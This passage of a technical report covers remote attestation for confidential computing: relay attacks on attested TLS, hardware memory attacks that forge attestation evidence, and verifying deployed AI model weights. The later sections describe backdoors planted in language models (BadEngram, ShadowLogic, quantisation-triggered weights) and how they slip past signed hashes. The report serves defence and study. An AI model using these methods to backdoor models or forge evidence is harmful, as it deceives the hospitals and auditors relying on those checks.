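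Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system before the researchers published their findings but missed the relay attack. One of its reviewers told Sardar that the team had not used formal methods, which analyze a protocol mathematically. A conventional review can examine each component carefully and still miss an attack that combines messages from two connections.

### How much the stolen key matters

The strongest objection to the severity of these findings is that the published attack on Cocos AI requires the server's temporary TLS key, which should exist only inside the confidential VM. An attacker who can read that VM's memory could take the patient records directly, without a relay. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists no known exploitation and rates the attack as not automatable, although it rates the technical impact as "total".

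Sardar and colleagues reply that keys can leak without a general break of the TEE. A bug in the VM's software could expose the key, or another system could create the key and keep a copy when it delivers it to the VM. A VM restored from an old snapshot might also generate the same "random" key twice. On some AMD Zen 5 processors, the RDSEED instruction could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, can use RDSEED as a source of randomness if built with that option. The researchers don't show that any attested TLS product generated a weak key this way, but an attacker could guess such a key without reading the VM's memory.

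The damage from a leaked key depends on how long the VM keeps using it. If the VM creates a new key for each connection, the attacker has to obtain each key before the handshake finishes. If it keeps one key until it restarts, a single leak lets the attacker impersonate the VM on every connection until then.

In the March message, Sardar goes further and argues that attestation in these products brings little security benefit and creates a false sense of security. That is too strong, because as long as the private key stays secret, evidence covering the public key ties the connection to the approved software, which an ordinary certificate can't do. The comparison with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL that also scored 7.5, is misleading too, because Heartbleed let strangers read parts of a server's memory over the internet without first stealing a key.

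Another objection, which Van Lare (2026) makes in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, is that the flaw lies in one way of using attestation and that the TEEs and their signed evidence still work as designed. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presented the problem as a possible flaw in confidential computing's protocol for establishing trust. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but he is right about where the flaw lies, because the ProVerif analysis assumes that the hardware is sound. (An attacker who steals the hardware's own signing key can fake evidence without a relay.) The hospital can therefore fix the problem with new software and keep its servers, but its records are at risk until it does.

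### Attesting after the handshake or releasing a secret

Attestation after the handshake uses an exporter, a value that both ends derive from the secrets of their finished connection. The hospital sends a nonce over the connection, and the VM returns evidence that covers the nonce and the exporter. Suppose an attacker sits in the middle:

| Connection | Exporter (invented value) |
|---|---|
| Hospital to attacker | 8c41 |
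| Attacker to genuine VM | 2f9a |

The VM's evidence covers 2f9a, the exporter value its software derived. The hospital expects 8c41, so it rejects the evidence. A stolen TLS key doesn't help the attacker, because it doesn't let them make the two connections produce the same exporter value.

This approach can also repeat the check on a connection that stays open for hours, whereas attestation during the handshake requires a new connection for each check. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) proposes carrying the messages as ordinary application data, which avoids changes to TLS.

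The drawback is that an encrypted connection exists before the hospital knows whether to trust the server. If a programmer forgets to make the application wait for attestation, it would send the records to an unchecked machine. In the minutes published as IETF's *SEAT*, the engineer Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation succeeds, and noted that formal analyses don't seem to cover this. In March 2026, slides from IETF (2026) listed work still to do on the protocol's formal analysis.

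Van Lare recommends releasing a secret before setting up the connection. The hospital checks each VM's evidence, gives a secret only to VMs that pass, and uses the secret to set up encrypted connections. A relay server never receives the secret, so it can't complete the connection. Trustee's key release from the previous section could serve as the first half of this scheme.

However, the secret has to reach the right VM, and its delivery needs the same protection as the records. If the hospital encrypts the secret with a public key from the evidence, anyone with the matching private key can read it. A secret shared by many VMs is also more valuable to steal, since one leak compromises them all.

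Van Lare's method doesn't prevent diversion to another location if the attacker runs the approved software on a genuine processor of the same model. He claims such diversion is impossible because the impostor machine couldn't pass attestation, but this machine would pass and receive the secret. To prevent that, the hospital has to restrict which individual machines it accepts, for instance by their chip identifiers. Participants in the IETF discussion asked how a client could obtain a trustworthy list of these identifiers. A provider could supply the list, but the hospital would then depend on the provider again.

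The hospital can combine the two methods. Its gateway can attest the VM after the handshake and release the records' decryption key over that same connection. It should also require an ordinary certificate for the expected hostname, which makes it harder for attackers who don't control that name to divert the connection.

### What the IETF has decided

The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested TLS. By late September 2026 it had adopted only one document, on use cases and security goals, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. Proposals for attestation during the handshake and after it both received new versions in September, but both were still individual drafts that the group had not endorsed. The group had therefore not rejected attestation during the handshake, even though an earlier draft had been withdrawn.

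The group's IETF charter complicates the choice because it bars the standard from changing existing TLS messages or the way TLS derives its keys. Sardar and colleagues' fix changes an existing message, so it appears to break this rule. In *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*, Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues made their competing proposal comply by placing the evidence inside the certificate message and separating its binding value from TLS's key derivation. Sardar and colleagues object that the resulting value contains no shared secret and so can't stop a relay.

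The use-case document had little support at first. IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* records a March 2026 poll in which six people thought it was ready for adoption, none opposed it and 13 had no opinion. The group plans to judge the technical proposals against this document. Sardar has a stake in the outcome because he is an author of both the use-case document and the proposal for attestation after the handshake. However, vendors have confirmed several of his attack findings, and other IETF participants have reproduced them.

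*Balancing Security and Deployability in the Selection of Attested TLS Protocol* (Labiod and Chen, 2026) argues for choosing the timing case by case, weighing security against compatibility with existing systems. This makes sense for a service that checks its servers mainly to catch configuration mistakes. A hospital that doesn't trust its provider can sacrifice less security for compatibility, because the provider controls the network and is in the best position to run a relay.

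### Proxies and load balancers

Cloud services often put a load balancer in front of their servers. Many load balancers end the client's TLS connection, decrypt each request and open a second connection to one of the servers, which puts even an honest load balancer in the same position as the attacker in a relay. If the load balancer runs outside a TEE, its operator can read the patient records there, even when the VM behind it has valid evidence.

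Attestation after the handshake would detect a load balancer that terminates TLS, because its connections to the client and to the VM have different exporters. The hospital's check would fail even though nobody is attacking, and an administrator might be tempted to disable it. If the evidence were bound to the server's public key instead, an operator could make the check pass by copying the VM's private key to the load balancer. Copying the key would create the condition for the relay attack without any break-in.

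The hospital has three safer options:

| Arrangement | What the load balancer sees | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| It forwards the TLS connection without decrypting it | Network addresses, timing and amount of traffic | It can't choose a server according to the content of a request |
| It runs inside its own TEE | The records, inside protected memory | The hospital must attest it and rely on it to attest the servers behind it |
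| The hospital encrypts each request for the VM before sending it over TLS | Encrypted requests | The applications at both ends need extra software and a key tied to the VM's evidence |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses the last arrangement. SEAT participants have also begun work on intermediaries, with a July 2026 draft, "Bridging Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocol Proxies". Some organisations decrypt outgoing traffic to scan it for malware. If the hospital does this, its scanner would also break the link between the evidence and the connection, so the hospital would have to exempt the agent's traffic or treat the scanner as another machine that can read the records.

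A load balancer may send the hospital's next connection to a different VM, even if it never decrypts traffic. The hospital therefore has to check evidence for each connection and can't rely on an earlier verdict for the same hostname. This is easy to overlook with TLS session resumption, which lets a returning client skip the certificate step by using a secret from an earlier connection. Servers behind one load balancer may share the keys needed to accept a resumed session. The ProVerif analysis didn't cover resumed handshakes, and *SEAT Architecture* (Ritz, 2026) treats resumption as a separate question of freshness. Until a standard addresses this, the hospital should turn resumption off or request new evidence after every resumed handshake.

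## What happens when the hardware's signing keys are stolen

Every check described so far assumes that the signing key exists only inside the chip. If an attacker has a copy, the hospital could end up sending its records to an ordinary computer, even if it writes a careful policy and attests after the handshake.

### Why one key is worse than one machine

An attacker who breaks into a server gets the data on it, but one who also takes its attestation key can collect data that would never have been there. The key is only a number, so it can be copied any number of times and used on any computer. Whoever holds it can sign evidence that the hospital's approved software is running in a TEE, even if no machine has ever run that software.

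A stolen key also defeats the protection against relay attacks. In the previous section's example, the attacker can create evidence containing the exporter value the hospital expects (8c41), the hospital's nonce and the approved launch measurement, then sign it with the stolen key so that it passes every check.

The verifier's policy determines how far the damage spreads. If the hospital accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can forge attestations with a key from any one of them, including a second-hand server the attacker owns. The forgeries work until Intel revokes the key or the hospital stops accepting it. Neither step recovers records that the hospital has already sent.

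### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC showed that they could steal such a key with under $1,000 of second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes how they recorded encrypted traffic using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and a memory module. They tested 5th-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

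The attack exploits these processors' deterministic memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. Suppose a VM stores "yes" or "no" at one address, and the encrypted forms are 4f and b2. An observer who learns that 4f means "yes" can read every later answer without decrypting anything. Recognisable patterns during a signing operation can reveal the signing key in the same way.

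The encryption also lacks replay protection. The processor can't tell whether encrypted data is the latest version, so an old copy put back in memory decrypts normally. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers had stronger protection, but it covered at most 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this protection so that servers could encrypt up to 1 TB.

The researchers took keys from Intel machines with the status UpToDate, Intel's highest level of trust. The stolen platform key certifies the quoting enclave, so they could use it to approve their own signing keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that one forged quote verified as UpToDate despite containing nonsensical measurements. The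 hospital's policy would reject those measurements, but an attacker could just as easily write in the approved values.

For AI customers, the GPU result is the most worrying. The team attacked dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX, and presented NVIDIA evidence from a different computer as if it came from their own. Two applications, a Jupyter notebook service and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA attestation while their workloads ran outside any TEE. The attack did not require an NVIDIA key. Normally, measured code in the confidential VM ensures that the GPU report comes from the VM's own GPU, but a forged CPU quote can make it look as if this code is running when it isn't.

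On AMD, the researchers extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL library inside a confidential VM. They don't report stealing AMD's attestation key, so the attack leaks data but doesn't directly produce false evidence. However, if the leaked key is the VM's TLS key, the attacker has the key needed for the relay attacks described in the previous section.

Protecting only the attestation keys would not be enough on Intel either. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX, shares one master key among all its validators. Chuang and colleagues obtained this key by attacking a single node's enclave, without using the stolen platform key.

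### Other attacks on memory

TEE.fail is one of several attacks that need access to a server's memory modules.

| Attack | Made public | Hardware | Access and equipment | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief access to a memory module; about $10 | A modified VM can show an approved measurement |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Interposer; under $1,000 | Steals a signing key |
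| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Interposer; about $50 | On AMD, brings back BadRAM's false measurements |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Interposer; under $1,000 | Steals a signing key on Intel |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Interposer; $159 in parts | On TDX, a modified VM can show an approved measurement |

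In BadRAM, a memory module reports a false size, which makes two addresses point to the same place in memory. AMD responded with firmware that checks the modules during start-up. Battering RAM gets past such checks because its interposer behaves normally at first and starts redirecting memory accesses only later, according to a statement on its developers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

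WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, whereas DDRop changes what the memory stores. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack of this kind to work on DDR5, the memory in current cloud servers. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026) discarded writes to memory so that the processor kept reading old data. They used this to replace a rogue VM's launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload, and Intel's TDX module then signed a report containing the false value. TDX's optional mode with stronger memory protection does not prevent this forgery.

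DDRop doesn't extract a key, so the attacker has to keep using the altered server. It is also harder to notice than TEE.fail. According to the DDRop paper, earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, while the DDRop interposer runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. After one visit to install it, the attacker can do everything else in software.

### When a genuine AMD chip signs a false report

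Several attacks published in 2026 work on AMD servers without physical access. The attacker needs only to control the host's software, a threat SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand.

The AMD Secure Processor keeps some of its security records in main memory, including the table showing which VM owns each page. It reaches them through the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the processor. Untrusted software can change some of this network's settings. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used this weakness to corrupt the ownership table during start-up. The Secure Processor then signed a false measurement with its real key.

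| Attack | What the attacker must control | False evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Yes |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Yes |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Yes, by forging the record that holds the report's data |
| Mior | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and an attached device | Yes |
| StackWarp | Host software | No, but it exposes secrets and can run code inside the VM |
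| Skyfall | Hypervisor | No, it leaks data |

The attacks that produce false evidence also let the host turn on debug mode in a customer's VM and read its memory, and they are reliable. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reports that its attack on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors always succeeded and took between 1 and 25 milliseconds. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) also reports a 100% success rate on both generations. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Mior read and changed a VM's memory in 1,000 out of 1,000 attempts, all on one Zen 5 processor.

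A leak can also undermine a valid report. According to The Hacker News (2026), StackWarp can recover an RSA private key from one faulty signature and let an attacker run code in the VM's kernel. The launch measurement would still be correct, but it would no longer describe the running software. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key using a test VM modified to pause at the right moment, and says a real attacker could step through the VM instead.

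These attacks leave the signing key in the chip, so an outsider can't use them to sign evidence on their own hardware. This limit doesn't protect a hospital from a hostile provider, because the provider controls the software on all its servers.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives Fabricked a severity score of 5.9 out of 10, which understates this risk. The score is lower because the attacker needs administrator rights, but in confidential computing the administrator may be the attacker. AMD also scored the loss of confidentiality as none, although Schlüter and colleagues could read the victim's memory as well as change it. A hospital that installs fixes in order of their scores would rank this one too low.

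### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD accepted Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus as vulnerabilities, but both AMD and Intel consider physical attacks out of scope. Intel announced that TEE.fail doesn't change its position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations for the same reason.

The threat model doesn't fully determine which attacks the companies fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another physical attack outside the threat model, for which AMD began releasing firmware fixes in December 2025. Firmware can't fix TEE.fail, however. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not update the memory encryption through microcode.

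The researchers reply that customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker could install an interposer through a data-centre insider, by tampering with the hardware during delivery, or through government-compelled access. Chuang and colleagues add that many blockchain networks accept any machine with valid evidence, wherever it is. Both sides describe the hardware accurately, so a customer's risk depends on who can open the server.

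In a large cloud, the vendors' assumption that attackers lack physical access is reasonable for outsiders and most employees. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google data centres with armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a live server and retrieve the data without a colleague noticing. The assumption fails if the provider itself is the attacker or acts under a government order. These physical controls also don't stop Fabricked or BreakFAST.

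In a colocation centre, companies keep their own servers in locked cages in someone else's building. If the hospital owns the servers, it can record every processor, seal the machines and restrict who opens the cage. The building's staff may still have a key, so an interposer that takes minutes to install is a realistic threat. If the hospital's AI supplier rents the cage instead, the supplier's staff can open the servers at any time. The hospital should treat that supplier as able to forge evidence unless it has independent assurance about the cage.

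In a network that anyone may join, an attacker can own the server and work on it for weeks, so the vendors' assumption that servers are physically protected does not hold. WireTap describes joining Secret Network's test network with forged evidence and receiving the secret from which the network derives its keys. It recommends against letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes. The commercial network that Patidar and colleagues describe has the same exposure because it runs confidential VMs on anonymous providers' servers.

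Adding operators to such a network makes secrets less safe. If 100 operators hold the same secret and each has an independent 1% chance of stealing it, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

Using more operators helps detect wrong results, because a single honest operator that repeats the calculation can expose an error. But the hospital's main concern is secrecy, so it should send records to as few operators as possible.

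### New firmware and new keys

When firmware can fix a flaw, the chip maker can restore trust through TCB recovery. The maker publishes the fix, updated machines get new keys, and verifiers raise the minimum version they accept. AMD machines, for example, get new keys with each TCB version.

The verifier also has to reject outdated firmware. For an earlier flaw, CVE-2024-56161, AMD lists a minimum SEV-SNP firmware version of 0x18 (24 in decimal) for EPYC 7003 processors. Until the hospital sets 24 as the minimum in its policy, a provider can keep the old firmware and still pass attestation.

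Updates also take time to arrive. The Hacker News reports that AMD's firmware for Mior dates from August 2026, but that AMD planned to give server makers the full platform update only in December, a month after the attack became public. The server makers then have to release their own versions, and the cloud provider has to install them. Until then, the hospital can either raise its minimum and lock out every server, or keep accepting machines that can forge evidence. For patient records, it is safer to raise the minimum and go a few weeks without the agent.

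TCB recovery doesn't stop the TEE.fail attack. Intel could issue new keys, but the memory encryption would stay the same, so anyone who still had the server and the interposer could steal the new keys too.

### Revocation

A chip maker can revoke a stolen key so that verifiers that check the revocation list reject its signatures, but someone has to discover the theft first. KU Leuven (2025) warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and a forged quote looks exactly like a real one. A verifier might become suspicious if the same processor appeared in many places at once, but this check could miss an attacker who needs the key only briefly, for example to steal one hospital's records.

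Revocation is also slower than theft. An attacker can reuse the same equipment to steal a key from another server. Revoking every vulnerable processor would stop this, but it would also shut down honest customers' machines.

### Lists of known machines

The hospital can keep a list of chip or platform identifiers and accept only the processors on it. It would then reject a key stolen from a processor in a stranger's garage, because that processor isn't on the list. Chuang and colleagues recommend this for processors known to be in safe places.

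The list doesn't help if the attacker steals a key from a listed machine. It also doesn't protect against Fabricked, BreakFAST or DDRop when the attacker operates a listed machine, because the evidence comes from that machine. In a large cloud, the list is hard to maintain because the provider regularly replaces servers and moves VMs between them.

### Custody and evidence of location

A list is only as reliable as the physical custody of the servers on it. Custody has to begin before a server enters the data centre, because someone could plant an interposer during delivery. If the server is second-hand, a previous owner may also have copied its key, and locking the machine away now won't invalidate the copy.

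A remote customer can't inspect the building, so the customer needs signed evidence of who holds the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares what providers offer:

| Service | Evidence of who holds the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | A virtual TPM key that Microsoft certifies | The TDX launch measurement covers Microsoft's layer, not the customer's operating system |
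| Google Cloud, ordinary confidential VMs | None for TDX or SEV-SNP | Anyone can run Google's published firmware elsewhere and get the same TDX measurements |
| Google Cloud, Confidential Space | A token that Google signs | It runs only containers |
| AWS Nitro, Amazon's isolation system | Amazon signs the attestation itself | It doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access |
| OVH and OpenMetal, smaller hosting companies | None | Their evidence looks the same as evidence from a private home |

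The essay reports that Google was working on a link between TDX evidence and its own machines. Intel has also published a general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a platform's unique identifier. After a suspected theft, the operator can reset the machine to give it a new identifier, so the old endorsement no longer matches. When the essay appeared, Intel had not yet released the tools, and no equivalent existed for AMD.

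Secret Network already uses location in its admission rules. Servers on Azure can join automatically because Microsoft's signature confirms their location, while other servers must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote. This keeps out attackers who tamper with a server at home, but it requires trusting Microsoft in a system that people chose so they wouldn't have to trust an operator.

Proof of Cloud, an alliance of TEE projects, instead sends people to confirm that a provider controls particular processors. This works even if the provider won't sign anything, but it scales poorly because someone has to check each processor. The alliance also plans continuous monitoring and a cryptographic check that links the processor to a TPM, but neither was in use when the essay appeared. Without them, a witness can confirm only where a processor was on the day of the visit, and someone could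 still attach an interposer the next day.

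## What can be attested about a model

Even if nobody has stolen a server's keys, its launch measurement covers very little of the AI, because the server usually loads the model's weights (the billions of numbers produced by training) after start-up. The hospital can learn which model will process its records only if measured software checks the model's files as the server loads them.

### The parts of a deployed model

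An agent's output depends on more than the model's weights. A tokenizer turns text into the numbered tokens that the model processes, a chat template combines instructions and user text into a single input, and a system prompt gives the model standing instructions. Many agents also use retrieval, in which software searches documents, such as the hospital's drug guidelines, and adds relevant passages to the input.

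| Part | When software can measure it | Changes that escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | While loading them | Edits in memory after loading |
| Tokenizer and chat template | While loading them | Any change, if the expected hashes cover only the weights |
| Configuration, such as the maximum input length | At start-up | Settings that an operator changes later or sends with a request |
| Inference code | At launch, or when the VM downloads the container | Code that the program fetches or generates while running |
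| System prompt | When the program reads the file | Text that other software adds to each request |
| Filters | When the program reads their rules | Changes to a filter that runs on another server |
| Document sources | At start-up, from a signed list | New or altered documents at an approved address |

MITRE's draft framework covers most of this table with seven AI controls. Four apply to files: the weights, a signed list of the model's files, the settings for prompts and filters, and a signed list of document sources. Operators use the other three at run time to watch the inference program for unusual behaviour, catch retrieval from unlisted sources, and collect reports from outside tools that detect drift in the model's outputs. The drift control is still a placeholder because Spina and colleagues leave the format of its evidence to a later revision.

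The list of document sources can contain addresses or hashes. If it contains the address of the drug database, someone can change a dosage there without affecting the evidence. Including a hash of the documents makes such a change detectable, but every legitimate update then requires a new reference value.

Leaving the smaller files out of the hash is risky. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata, which developers often leave unsigned even when they sign the weights. *ShadowLogic* (2025) puts a backdoor in the computational graph, the part of some model files that lists the operations to perform, so a checksum of the weights stays the same. Hashing all the files would expose both changes.

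### Three ways to check the weights

Spina and colleagues argue that hashing a model of more than 100 GB at start-up takes too long. The time for a separate hashing pass is

time = size ÷ throughput.

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. Hashing it at 0.5 GB per second takes 280 seconds, or nearly five minutes. This is consistent with the several minutes that *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives for 100 GB on a CPU.

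Whether this delays the agent depends on when the data is hashed. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) timed a 140 GB download at 2,220 seconds. Hashing the data during the download made no measurable difference. Hashing it in a second pass added 1,187 seconds (53%), for a total of 3,407 seconds. The second pass processed about 118 MB per second, close to the test disk's limit of 131 MB per second, so most of the delay came from reading the disk again, and a faster hash function would hardly have helped.

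A full hash also leaves a gap if the program checks the file on disk and then reads it again to load it. The host controls the disk and can swap the contents between the two reads. To close the gap, the program has to copy the weights into the VM's protected memory, hash that copy and load the model from it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) instead hashes the weights once they are in GPU memory, up to 269 times faster than its CPU baseline. It assumes that the user's machine can be trusted, so a remote hospital would still need attestation of the program doing the hashing.

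A hash tree avoids the gap by checking each piece of the file whenever the VM reads it. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in TEEs, builds such a tree much as a transparency log does, with 4 KB blocks of the weights as the entries and a 32-byte root hash. For 140 GB this gives about 34 million blocks. Their hashes take up

34 million × 32 bytes ≈ 1.1 GB,

or 0.8% of the model's size, which matches the overhead Tinfoil measured.

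The root hash goes into the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers. In Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the VM checks its configuration file against a hash on the command line, then attaches the weights, and only then starts its services. If the host alters a block, the kernel returns a read error and the inference program never receives the bad data. Tinfoil reports that this verification makes loading from a fast drive take about 80% longer. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed.

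Anyone can download a public model's weights and recompute the root hash. If the weights are secret, the hospital can still see whether the root hash has changed since last week, but it can't check which weights the hash was computed from.

The third method is authenticated encryption, which Spina and colleagues recommend. The model's owner encrypts the weights with a secret key, and the encryption adds a short tag to the data. A key service sends the key to the VM after attestation. Decryption checks the tag and fails if someone without the key has altered the encrypted file.

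| Method | What the VM needs in advance | Measured cost | Who could substitute other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hash during download | The expected hash | Under 0.1% of download time | The host, if the VM reads the disk again after the check |
| Full hash in a second pass | The expected hash | 53% of download time | The host, if the VM reads the disk again after the check |
| Hash tree | The root hash | About 80% of loading time | Nobody, while the VM's kernel works correctly |
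| Authenticated decryption | The secret key | No figure in MITRE's draft | Anyone who has the key |

### Is authenticated decryption as good as a hash?

MITRE's draft claims that authenticated decryption provides "equivalent integrity assurance" without the delay of hashing. This is true when the attacker can change the stored file but does not have the key, as with an employee who manages the cloud provider's disks. Bozhko's *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms* defines the integrity guarantee against an attacker who lacks the secret key.

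The claim fails against an attacker who has the key. The same key encrypts and decrypts, so a dishonest employee of the model's owner could encrypt a different model with it, and the VM would decrypt that model without an error. With a hash, the employee would have to find a different model with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody knows how to do.

Old versions cause a similar problem. If the owner encrypted last year's model with the same key, the host can supply that file and decryption will succeed. AES-GCM, a common encryption algorithm, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one operation, so a 140 GB model must be split into at least three pieces. The software has to authenticate the version and position of each piece, or the host could reorder them or mix pieces of two versions.

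The draft also calls for a digest as attestation evidence but doesn't specify how to compute it. If the digest is a SHA-256 hash of the encrypted file, the VM has to hash 140 GB after all. Even then, some encryption algorithms allow one encrypted file to decrypt to different contents under different keys. Bozhko lists protection against this, called key commitment, as an extra property that ordinary authenticated encryption need not have.

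The time saved is small in any case. Decryption also has to read every byte, and Kliukovkin's measurements suggest that a VM could hash the data as it arrives with almost no added delay. It is better to decrypt the weights, hash the decrypted data in the same pass, and extend a run-time register with the result. Encryption then only has to keep the weights secret, because the hash identifies them.

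A customer who relies on decryption alone has to trust everyone who can use the key to encrypt. That includes the model's owner, the people who control the key service, and the software in every VM that receives the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) compares three places to run the key service. The paper is mainly about theft of the weights, but the choice also affects who could replace them:

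| Where the key service runs | Who must be honest, besides the model's owner |
|---|---|
| In the cloud provider's own key service | The provider, and anyone who can edit the key's access policy |
| On the model owner's machine | That machine's administrators |
| Inside the TEE | The authors of the measured software |

Moving the key into the TEE leaves the fewest people to trust, but the owner still chooses which weights to encrypt. In all three cases, the hospital can check the weights independently only if it also receives a hash.

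### What a signature adds

The hospital needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash. If it copies the hash from the page where it downloads the model, an attacker who controls the page can replace both the model and the hash. A signature solves this by tying the hash to a named signer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) publishes a format, OMS, in which the developer lists the hashes of the weights, configuration, tokenizer and any datasets, and signs the list. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, and OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also adopted the format.

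Developers can sign a model with an existing online account instead of guarding a key for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains how this works with Sigstore, a free signing service. The developer logs in, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. To verify a model, the user has to name the expected signer, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a bad model with their own account and it would pass verification.

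Provenance records describe where a file came from. A record in the SLSA format names the source repository and the build environment, and a bill of materials lists the components. Each is a statement by whoever signed it, so a developer can sign a false claim about the training data and the signature will still verify.

As with signed container images, an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older version. Kliukovkin points out that a different model from the same signer would also pass the signature check. The policy should therefore name the model and version as well as the signer. It should also refuse to start the agent when the signature is missing, because the attacker could delete it.

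The biggest gap in current practice is that developers usually sign the original weights, but many users run a quantised copy made by someone else. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that use GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded enough about the build for an outsider to recreate the file exactly.

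Liu and Tsai did, however, recreate seven of the eight files they tried, which came from four repositories. The seven came out identical on a PC-type processor after they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part. Publishers could fix much of the problem by recording these details. Until they do, the hospital should quantise the signed weights itself and use the hash of the result. A third party's signature on a quantised file shows only who made the file, and that person could have added a backdoor before signing.

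### Approved bytes can still be dangerous

A matching hash proves that the model's bytes are the approved ones. It doesn't show that the model is free of backdoors, was trained on the stated data, or is accurate or safe.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The hospital's model might write good letters until a record contains an unusual phrase, then leave out the patient's allergies. *BadEngram* (2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing a small part of a model. The attack targets models that look up stored information in a memory table, but it doesn't have to change the table itself. In a full-size Qwen model, it alters six tensors (arrays of weights) that feed the table's contents into the rest of the network.

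*BadEngram* also tests a defence that checks a model against a signed list of hashes. The list was signed for the clean model, and the check was repeated after the backdoor was installed. It rejected the altered model and identified exactly the six changed tensors. If an attacker working for the developer had changed the tensors before the list was signed, the hashes would have matched. *BadEngram* states that its check doesn't detect malicious files "signed at the source".

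Rebuilding the file doesn't help in that case either. An attacker can design full-precision weights that become harmful only after someone quantises them. Liu and Tsai note that an honest rebuild would then reproduce the harmful file exactly.

A model's hash also doesn't show whether the model is accurate. The hash of a model that confuses two drugs looks as random as the hash of one that doesn't. Somebody has to test the model before its hash goes on the approved list, and attestation can then show that the server runs the model they tested.

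### Signing the result of an evaluation

Attestation can also cover the test itself. In an attested evaluation, measured software in a TEE runs a named test on a named model and signs the result. This is useful when the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the questions, since a developer who saw the questions could train the model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built such a system:

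1. The TEE starts and creates a key pair. Its evidence includes the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the evidence. The developer encrypts the model for the TEE, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The TEE hashes everything it receives and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
4. The TEE signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, test program and questions to a single score, and publishes it in a transparency log.
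5. Later, another TEE loads the model for users only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the model, the prompt and the score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues compared the enclave with ordinary machines using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU | GPU |
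|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Rate of toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
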